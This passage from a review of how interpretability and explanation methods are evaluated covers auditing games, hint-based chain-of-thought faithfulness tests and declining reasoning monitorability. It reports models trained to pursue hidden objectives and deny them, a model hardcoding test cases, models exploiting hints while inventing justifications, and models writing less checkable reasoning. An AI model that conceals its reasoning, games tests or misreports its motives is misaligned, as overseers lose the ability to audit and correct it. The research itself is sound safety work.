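Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether neurons had the effects that their labels suggested. For a neuron labelled as representing years, they would replace its activation with the one from a prompt about another year while the model completed "The year after 2023 is", and check whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no causal effect, even for neurons whose labels scored highest. The labels could still describe the neurons' activations correctly, because a neuron can respond to years without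 the model depending on it alone.

As a control, the researchers paired each label with a random neuron. These pairs had an average F1 of 0.00, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4's own pairs, so the labels did contain information. The researchers then let a simple classifier combine several neurons, and F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar labels. This higher score is much weaker evidence for the labels, because the classifier scored nearly as well, 0.69, with 16 random neurons.

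### Networks with a known answer

The controls so far use either wrong explanations or networks that have learned nothing. To test whether a method finds the right explanation when one exists, researchers need a network they already understand.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Researchers can then compare a circuit found in the transformer with the program that produced it. Miller and colleagues studied the effects of different ablations in a tiny transformer compiled with Tracr.

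The compiled weights weren't trained, so results on them may not carry over to trained networks. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in activation space, whereas trained networks probably represent many concepts in shared directions. A method might recover every compiled circuit and still fail on GPT-2, or it might fail on compiled networks because their activations are so unusual.

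InterpBench, a collection of networks that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, partly addresses this because its networks have weights more like those of ordinary networks. They learn these weights by gradient descent, but the training also encourages them to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen circuit predicts, and discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Their circuits are probably still easier to find than those in ordinary networks, because the training discourages the back-up routes that complicate circuits such as the one for IOI.

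Even when researchers know the program a network runs, they can't always determine which circuit is the right one. In the compiled transformer, whether the connection carrying token positions belonged to the circuit depended on whether the researchers zeroed or resampled it.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations for a similar purpose. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, added together about 20 of them at a time, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on the sums. When every direction was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of these, BatchTopK, had found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions, so the others failed at a task that was possible.

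When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The artificial directions were active independently of each other, unlike real features, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder.

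Some parts of ordinary trained networks also have known functions. In an image classifier, training assigns each neuron in the last layer to one category, such as espresso. Oikarinen and colleagues used each metric to score every pairing of these neurons with a set of concepts, then measured how consistently the metric ranked correct pairs above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored highest at 0.88, while F1 scored 0.81 and recall scored 0.67.

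Precision scored 0.80, almost the same as F1, even though it had failed the missing-labels test. This is probably because most of the wrong concepts in this experiment were different things from the correct one, and precision is good at rejecting those. It has trouble rejecting a label that is right but too narrow, and few of the wrong pairs would have had such a label.

### Choosing a control that is hard enough

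Almost any test will reject an explanation that is wrong in every way. A more informative control has the same advantages as the real explanation and lacks only the thing being claimed.

| Claim | Easy control | Harder control |
|---|---|---|
| This map shows which pixels the classifier uses | Randomly chosen pixels | A map, by the same method, of a classifier trained for another task on the same images |
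| This neuron responds to cats | The label of a random neuron | "Animal" or "black cat" |
| The model learned this feature in training | A feature of a network that receives noise | A feature of random layers on top of trained word embeddings |
| This circuit performs addition | Random connections | A circuit of the same size for another task |

Harder controls can change the conclusion. Circuits made of large components seem important for a task when researchers compare them with random components, but removing a different task's circuit can do almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit.

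The control should also get as much searching as the real feature. If a researcher tries 20 intervention strengths for the real feature and reports the best, they should do the same for the random feature. Birardi and Paulo did this in the experiment on state capitals, which is why the low success rate of their random features is convincing. Huang's random neurons became hard to beat only when a classifier was trained on them, as was done for the labelled neurons.

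A control can be too hard because it isn't really wrong. A classifier with one random layer may still work much as before, and an autoencoder whose directions stay near random ones may still learn a good deal. If such a control scores well, either the test or the control might be at fault. Researchers can find out which by checking the control directly, for example by measuring whether the randomised classifier has lost its accuracy, or on how many inputs "black cat" fails to match the neuron's activity.

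*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* calls for subtler checks than randomising a whole layer. One way is to remove 5%, 10% and then 50% of the inputs that a label covers, and report the smallest error that the score reliably detects. How small that error needs to be depends on what the explanation is used for. If the developer's tests only reject a refusal feature when it misses half of the attempts to get around the model's refusals, passing them is no evidence that the feature would catch 19 out of 20.

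## Does the explanation help the people or programs that use it?

A refusal feature could pass all of these tests and still be no use to the developer, who might have spotted the same attempts just by reading the chats. Whether an explanation helps depends on who uses it, what they are trying to do and how well they could do it without the explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, two of which test explanations with people. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work. For example, doctors use a diagnostic system to make diagnoses. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. Members of the public can often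 do such tasks, so these studies are cheaper and can be larger.

In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a property that they take as a sign of a good explanation, such as having few parts, without running experiments on people. Faithfulness and reconstruction scores are measures of this kind if someone uses them as evidence that an explanation will be useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

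Their scheme dates from before language models could act as users. An AI agent that audits a model for hidden behaviour is a real user if companies intend agents to do that work, but only a stand-in if people will be reading the explanations.

### Helpful compared with what?

User utility is a difference in performance:

U = A(with the explanation) − A(baseline)

Here A is a score on the task, such as the share of correct predictions. The meaning of U depends on the baseline.

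| Baseline | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The explanation improves performance, for whatever reason |
| A wrong or uninformative explanation | The content of the explanation matters, and not just the extra attention it attracts |
| The raw input and output alone | The explanation adds something the user could not work out from them |
| An explanation written by a person | The method does better than a human explainer |

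When researchers test whether explanations help users, they leave out wrong explanations more often than any other baseline. Users should benefit from correct explanations without being persuaded by wrong ones. If a study shows them only correct explanations, researchers can't tell whether they would have believed anything they were shown.

### Predicting a model's answers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped 32 students predict the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations included LIME and a prototype method that shows the most similar example stored in the model.

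In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

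The students never saw an explanation of the input they were being tested on, because it could have revealed the model's output, as LIME's explanations do. The models were also right more than 80% of the time, so a student could have scored well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs for the forward test so that the model was wrong on half of them.

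LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. On film reviews it raised accuracy by only 1 point. The prototype method raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests but not in the forward tests. No other method had a clear effect. The two positive results are fairly weak, because Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons by type of data and ten by type of test, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. The students also always made predictions without explanations before making them with explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains.

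Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. These ratings did not predict whether the student then got the answer right. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated but produced no clear improvement.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided the practice problem by putting each participant in only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks involving image classifiers. Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers on seven new images without heat maps. Each participant went through this procedure three times. One group got uninformative maps, which showed what stands out in an image but were made without using the classifier.

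Colin and colleagues divide by the baseline instead of subtracting it, so a utility of 1 means no improvement over having no explanation.

| Task | Uninformative map | Best of six attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The husky classifier had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. With maps from the best method, Grad-CAM, participants predicted the classifier's answers correctly 82% of the time, compared with 62% without maps. The uninformative maps gave no such benefit, so the gain didn't come from just seeing a heat map. Those maps made little difference on any task, and participants who saw them scored slightly above the baseline on leaves, so there is little evidence for Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

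No method helped on the fox task. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image matter to the classifier, but not which features of those parts matter. For example, it can show that the ears matter without showing whether the classifier responds to pointed ears or round ones. In support of this, they found that the highlighted parts of the two kinds of fox looked more alike than the highlighted parts in the other two tasks. Their account is sensible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

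They also checked whether a common faithfulness score, based on removing the highest-ranked pixels, predicted how useful a method was to participants. Some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful. This is a good reason not to use that score as a substitute for testing explanations with people, though six methods, three tasks and one score are too few to show that faithfulness makes explanations less useful.

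### Faults that nobody has thought of

The background in the husky photographs is easy to recognise once a heat map highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what fault to look for. They added artificial cues to training data and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. They then tested attributions, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an answer. These methods were ineffective at detecting a cue the user didn't already know about, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

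Attributions could also wrongly indicate that a model relied on a cue. A developer might then spend weeks repairing a fault the model doesn't have.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some methods may be effective for unknown cues. But it compares explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that don't. A developer with one suspect model usually has no clean copy to compare it with, and has to notice the problem from the explanation alone.

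### Advice that people accept too easily

Explanations can also change how much people rely on a model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as the participants were. The advice improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

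Explanations can seem to help when they only make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an AI adviser is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and people who reject its advice give the opposite answer. Without explanations, people accept 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% of each. Their correct answers rise from 62 to 74, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

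| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right answers in total | 62 | 74 |

Total accuracy rises by 12 points even though people now catch fewer of the adviser's mistakes. If the adviser were right on only 30 questions, the same change would lower the total from 42 to 34. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people accept right advice and wrong advice.

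Explanations don't always have this effect. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites a study of a model that guessed people's ages from photographs, in which none of the explanations changed how much participants trusted it.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Most of the human studies involve small classifiers and heat maps. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few tests of people using newer tools, an auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the model and searches of its training data. According to Anthropic, the teams had different levels of access to the model and the data. The game shows that people can find a hidden objective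 with such tools, but we can't tell how much any one tool contributed.

The game is also hard to repeat, because the teams now know the answer. AI agents can play it any number of times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas.

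Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text. The target model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide the reason.

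The auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and use tools. It won if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. Listing odd behaviours was not enough. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could not search the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

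This is a real but narrow gain over a reasonable baseline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. NLAs also gave no benefit when agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost at once. The results also depended on the choice of layer, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

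The grading rule probably helped the NLAs. The researchers added a clause crediting evidence from inside the model after finding that an earlier rule gave it too little weight. That seems fair, but it means an agent could win largely by repeating an NLA description that called the behaviour a known reward-model bias. The description was true in this case, but the experiment varied only the agent's tools, not the accuracy of their output, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have rejected a false description.

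### Fifty-six models instead of one

Testing on a single target model gives a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models were also trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

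The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the target, and the most successful of them raised the rate to 58%. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

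Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In other runs, the agent saw the evidence but didn't recognize its significance. For example, one target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. Sparse autoencoder features for that model referred to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

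Wrong evidence also harmed the agent's performance. One tool steered the target's activations towards honesty, but the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The agent investigated these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with no tool. This is close to a test of a wrong explanation, although the researchers did not plan it as one. Their scoring would miss cases where wrong evidence misleads the agent less severely, because the agent loses no credit for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right.

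### Does the tool add anything to the transcript?

In these games, researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour that had arisen without such training. Its procedure, CHIVE, runs a model on real users' prompts, picks out surprising responses, and edits the prompts to find what causes them.

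For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code defining a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The parameter names evidently caused this kind of mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses with max and min but in only 1 of 30 with a and b.

Each such experiment supplies a question with a known answer. Another language model, the predictor, sees the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the frequency by 15 or less. Some predictors could also query a tool up to five times.

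The table gives the results for 1,294 questions about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that matters than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
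| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools still affected the predictions. With the NLA, Opus more often concluded that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

In one case, Gemma was asked about Twitch streamers' goals and looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

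Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because they describe concepts but not how one leads to another. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. This would also explain why the same tools do better in auditing games. A model trained to have a secret tends to have something in its activations that isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often a detail of the prompt, which the predictor already has.

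A real investigator would also edit prompts and steer the model. The test did not allow this because it would come close to running the experiment the predictors had to predict. Better prompting might also make the tools more useful, although Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to find better ways to use them, without success. The result is still convincing for the use they tested, which is reading activations to decide between possible causes.

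### Useful hypotheses among false claims

People often defend unreliable tools by saying that they suggest ideas which someone can then check. Suppose a tool proposes 20 causes for a strange behaviour, only one is right, and each takes ten minutes to check. An investigator who had no idea of the cause will find it within 200 minutes. If the investigator can't check the proposals, the list is nearly useless.

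Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case of this kind. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples had paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples, so their conclusion did not depend on the rest of the descriptions being accurate.

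Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions can be useful even when most of their claims are false or unsupported. They gave a language model descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic, without the original text. The model correctly answered 79 to 86% of questions about the text's properties, such as its topic or tense, even though the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the descriptions' claims. In an example from another NLA, the source text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives several invented names instead, but a reader would still learn that the passage reveals someone's real name.

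These results are consistent with CHIVE's because the two studies used different baselines. The reader in the Lek study had only the description, so anything the description conveyed about the text counted as a gain. CHIVE's predictors already had the conversation, so only new information could help them.

Karvonen and colleagues also question whether NLAs are needed to suggest hypotheses. They took four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to a cause, described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for their five best guesses. In every case, the cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

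This is the right baseline, but the test is probably too easy. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which could have affected the details they included. One of the four cases, planning ahead in a rhyming couplet, repeats a result Anthropic published in 2025, so the newer model may have learned of it in training. A list of five guesses also doesn't show which to check first, whereas the repeated references to Russian gave the investigators a reason to look at the training data. But four cases are not much evidence that NLAs help, either. Nobody has yet tested whether investigators find an unknown cause faster with an NLA than with a list of guesses from an ordinary language model.

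### From agents to people

An agent's success with a tool is weak evidence that people would succeed with it. An NLA for Claude writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A CHIVE predictor could request 160 descriptions to answer one question, which at that length would total about 80,000 tokens, as long as a short novel. Few people would read that much to answer a question such as whether renaming two parameters matters. The students in Hase and Bansal's study had trouble remembering what they had learned from just 16 examples.

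Readers also differ in what they already know. Karvonen and colleagues trained a model to explain its own behaviour, and found that the explanations helped weaker language models predict what it would do but misled stronger ones. A human reader might resemble either group. The difference between Gemini and the other predictors suggests that a result for one capable agent may not hold even for another capable one.

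An agent's failure with a tool may not carry over to people either. A person who saw features about competitive programming might well have asked the model to solve a programming problem. Anyone designing a tool for human auditors therefore has to test it on them, and agents are best used before that to discard weak designs.

Few of these studies measured both whether right explanations help and whether wrong ones mislead. Colin and colleagues did so for people, although their uninformative maps were not designed to be convincing. Lek and colleagues did something similar for a language model, by comparing the right description with one from a closely related text that has a different answer. If the text is "Alice lent Bob a book", the other might be "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured

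S = ln [ p(right answer | right description) / p(right answer | related description) ]

A description that conveys only that someone lent a book gives S = 0. NLA training raised the average S from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. After training, the right description typically made the right answer 3 to 11 times as probable as the wrong one.

This shows that the descriptions carry specific information. But the reader had no way to notice when a description was wrong, so the test can't measure how readily a reader believes a wrong one. Measuring that requires a reader who has other evidence to check the description against. For example, an auditor could receive the full conversation along with NLA descriptions taken from a different one, without being told about the swap. If the auditor's predictions were worse than with the conversation alone, that would show that the auditor had believed descriptions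 that didn't fit the conversation.

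## Are a model's own stated reasons a good explanation?

Anyone can read what a model writes about itself, while reading its activations takes special tools. Many language models reason in ordinary language before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. A model can also give its reasons afterwards, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1.

A chain of thought can help produce the answer, because each new token depends on the text the model has already written, but an explanation written after the answer can't. Both kinds can misstate what determined the answer, and how good they look depends heavily on the test.

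### Planting a hint

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to influence its answer with a hint. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the hint.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported the results of this test for two models that write long chains of thought, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen A, and another was fake metadata containing an answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For a group of more worrying hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of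 the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity.

The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings their stated reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often contained an invented argument for the wrong answer.

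*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if it leaves out information relevant to the final decision. Hardly any explanation could fully meet that standard. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people also leave out many influences when they explain their own decisions. That is a good defence when the missing influence was slight, but it is weaker here, because inventing an argument is worse than omitting an influence, and because the test counts only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

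Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the set-up was contrived. They also note that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought, and that a model might have to reveal its real reasoning on harder tasks.

### Do newer models still follow hints?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests can only score a model when the hint influences it, which stops happening as models improve. They cite Anthropic's document on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

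A later replication at Redwood Research, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, found that the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. It tested 30 models with six kinds of hint, and all of the models still sometimes followed wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely followed a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. But when a black square had marked the chosen option in ten earlier examples, it picked a wrong option with the same mark 24% of the time. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely mentioned them, although the replication had access only to summaries of their reasoning.

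So hint tests still work, but their scores are less reliable than they look. Anthropic's method has to correct for switches that the hint didn't cause. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 10. If switches made by chance are spread evenly across these three options, the hint didn't cause about 5 of the 30. If the model mentions the hint in 10 of those 30 answers, it scores 10 out of 25, or 40%.

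This correction fails when the hint is right. The test then uses only questions that the model got wrong the first time, and on a second attempt the model may find the right answer without using the hint. It then has no hint use to report, but the test still counts it as unfaithful. In the replication, models scored higher on faithfulness after wrong hints than after right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Dropping every question that a model sometimes got right without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points.

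The faithfulness score also depends on which model judges the reasoning. In the replication, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether R1 had relied on a hint and said so, and R1 scored far higher than Anthropic had reported. When Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the score was close to Anthropic's. Nobody had correct labels for the transcripts, so it isn't clear which judge was right, and the original 39% is best treated as a rough figure.

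Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, found that when a model is asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, it sometimes says yes both times and gives a sensible-looking argument for each. Mayne and colleagues think this kind of test will stop working too, because it depends on models making mistakes.

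### Predicting the answer to a related question

Mayne and colleagues instead measure how much a model's explanation helps language models predict its other answers. Hase and Bansal ran a similar test in which students made the predictions.

For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the decision. It has to predict what the first model will decide about another patient, who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The predictor makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

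NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. An NSG of 100% means that the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they do more harm than good.

The choice of related questions matters as much as the formula. Many earlier tests created them by inserting random words or having a language model invent variations, and some of the resulting questions made no medical sense. Related questions can also be too different from the original. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, a predictor can't use that explanation to work out the model's answer about a pea and a dollar bill without also knowing what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues therefore took both cases in each pair from the same real dataset.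 They used seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, with 1,000 pairs from each.

Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Accuracy, averaged over five predictors, rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG was between 11% and 36.5%. For the best models, the explanations eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors. The conclusion was the same when chains of thought replaced the explanations written for users.

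A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation of the answer, even one from another model. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (for example, Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5) that had given the same answer.

| Models explained | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
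| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the advantage is small. Explanations by other models provided 88 to 95% of the gain, so most of it doesn't depend on a model's access to its own workings. Those explanations may well have been accurate, since different models probably weigh age and chest pain in similar ways. But a high NSG alone is weak evidence that an explanation is grounded in the model that wrote it.

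The averages also hide some bad failures. Between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 13 to 15% for the two smallest models and 6 to 9% for the others. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

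Explanations that seem to conceal a social bias, like the one in that example, weren't the usual pattern. When models predicted income, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in race, sex or age didn't. The models seem to have struggled to describe how they used the most relevant facts. Inconsistent answers explain some of the failures, since nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Even so, a predictor that always chose Gemma-3-27B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 91%, while the model's explanations reached 34.9%.

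### Why the two results are compatible

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from age and chest pain, but copies the answer whenever a file's metadata contains one. Its explanations always cite age and chest pain and never mention the metadata. Someone who reads them could predict its diagnoses well on ordinary files, which don't contain the answer, so the model would do well on the prediction test. It would score zero on the hint test, because its explanations would omit the planted answer it copied.

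A hint test uses only inputs on which one chosen cause changed the answer and checks whether the model names that cause, while the prediction test uses ordinary cases and checks whether the stated reasons carry over from one to the next. A hint test can also be run as a prediction test with a single question, by asking what the model would answer if someone removed the hint. A reader who knows that the model relied on the metadata would expect a different answer, while a reader who has seen only medical reasons would not. Mayne and colleagues never ask this question, because their patient records contain no planted answers.

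Which result matters more depends on how the explanations will be used. A hospital that wants to know how a model will treat its next hundred patients can learn something from the model's explanations. A developer who wants to catch a model cheating needs to find a cause that the explanation may omit, and a good average on patient records doesn't show that the explanation will include it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The prediction results don't refute this, since about two-thirds of the predictors' errors remained even with the best explanations. But the results are evidence against ignoring stated reasons altogether.

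### Reasoning that is unfaithful but informative

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it doesn't describe every influence on the answer. METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model plan and remember intermediate results, rather than as a story about how the model thinks.

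If a model can't solve a problem without a chain of thought, its reasoning has to appear there in some form. METR modified Anthropic's hint experiments to study such cases. According to PulseAugur's summary, models were almost always faithful when the reasoning was complex enough to require a chain of thought. METR also built a detector that identified with high accuracy whether a model had used a hint, even when its stated reasoning was unfaithful.

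The detector shows that a text can be good evidence even when it is a bad explanation. If a chain of thought gives reasons for one answer and then abruptly switches to another, a reader can suspect an outside influence that is missing from the stated reasons. But a reader who accepts those reasons will still be misled.

### When models write less of their reasoning down

METR's argument depends on models needing the scratchpad, and by late 2026 they needed it less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can work out what a model did from what it wrote. In some of OpenAI's tests, the monitor has to judge whether a planted hint influenced the answer. In others, it has to judge which steps the model took on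 a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model's code cheats. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed in several sets of tasks but remained in two others. In one of these, a set of health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of the change. Yet Astra acknowledged the change in its final answers to the same questions more often than Sol did. A model's reasoning before an answer and its explanation to the user can therefore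 differ in faithfulness, so researchers should test them separately.

Astra can also control what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as to avoid certain words. Astra followed them 60.9% of the time when its chain of thought was roughly 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told not to think about a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI's launch page for Astra attributes the model's lower monitorability to its greater control over its chain of thought on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard problem inside unrelated text.

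*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

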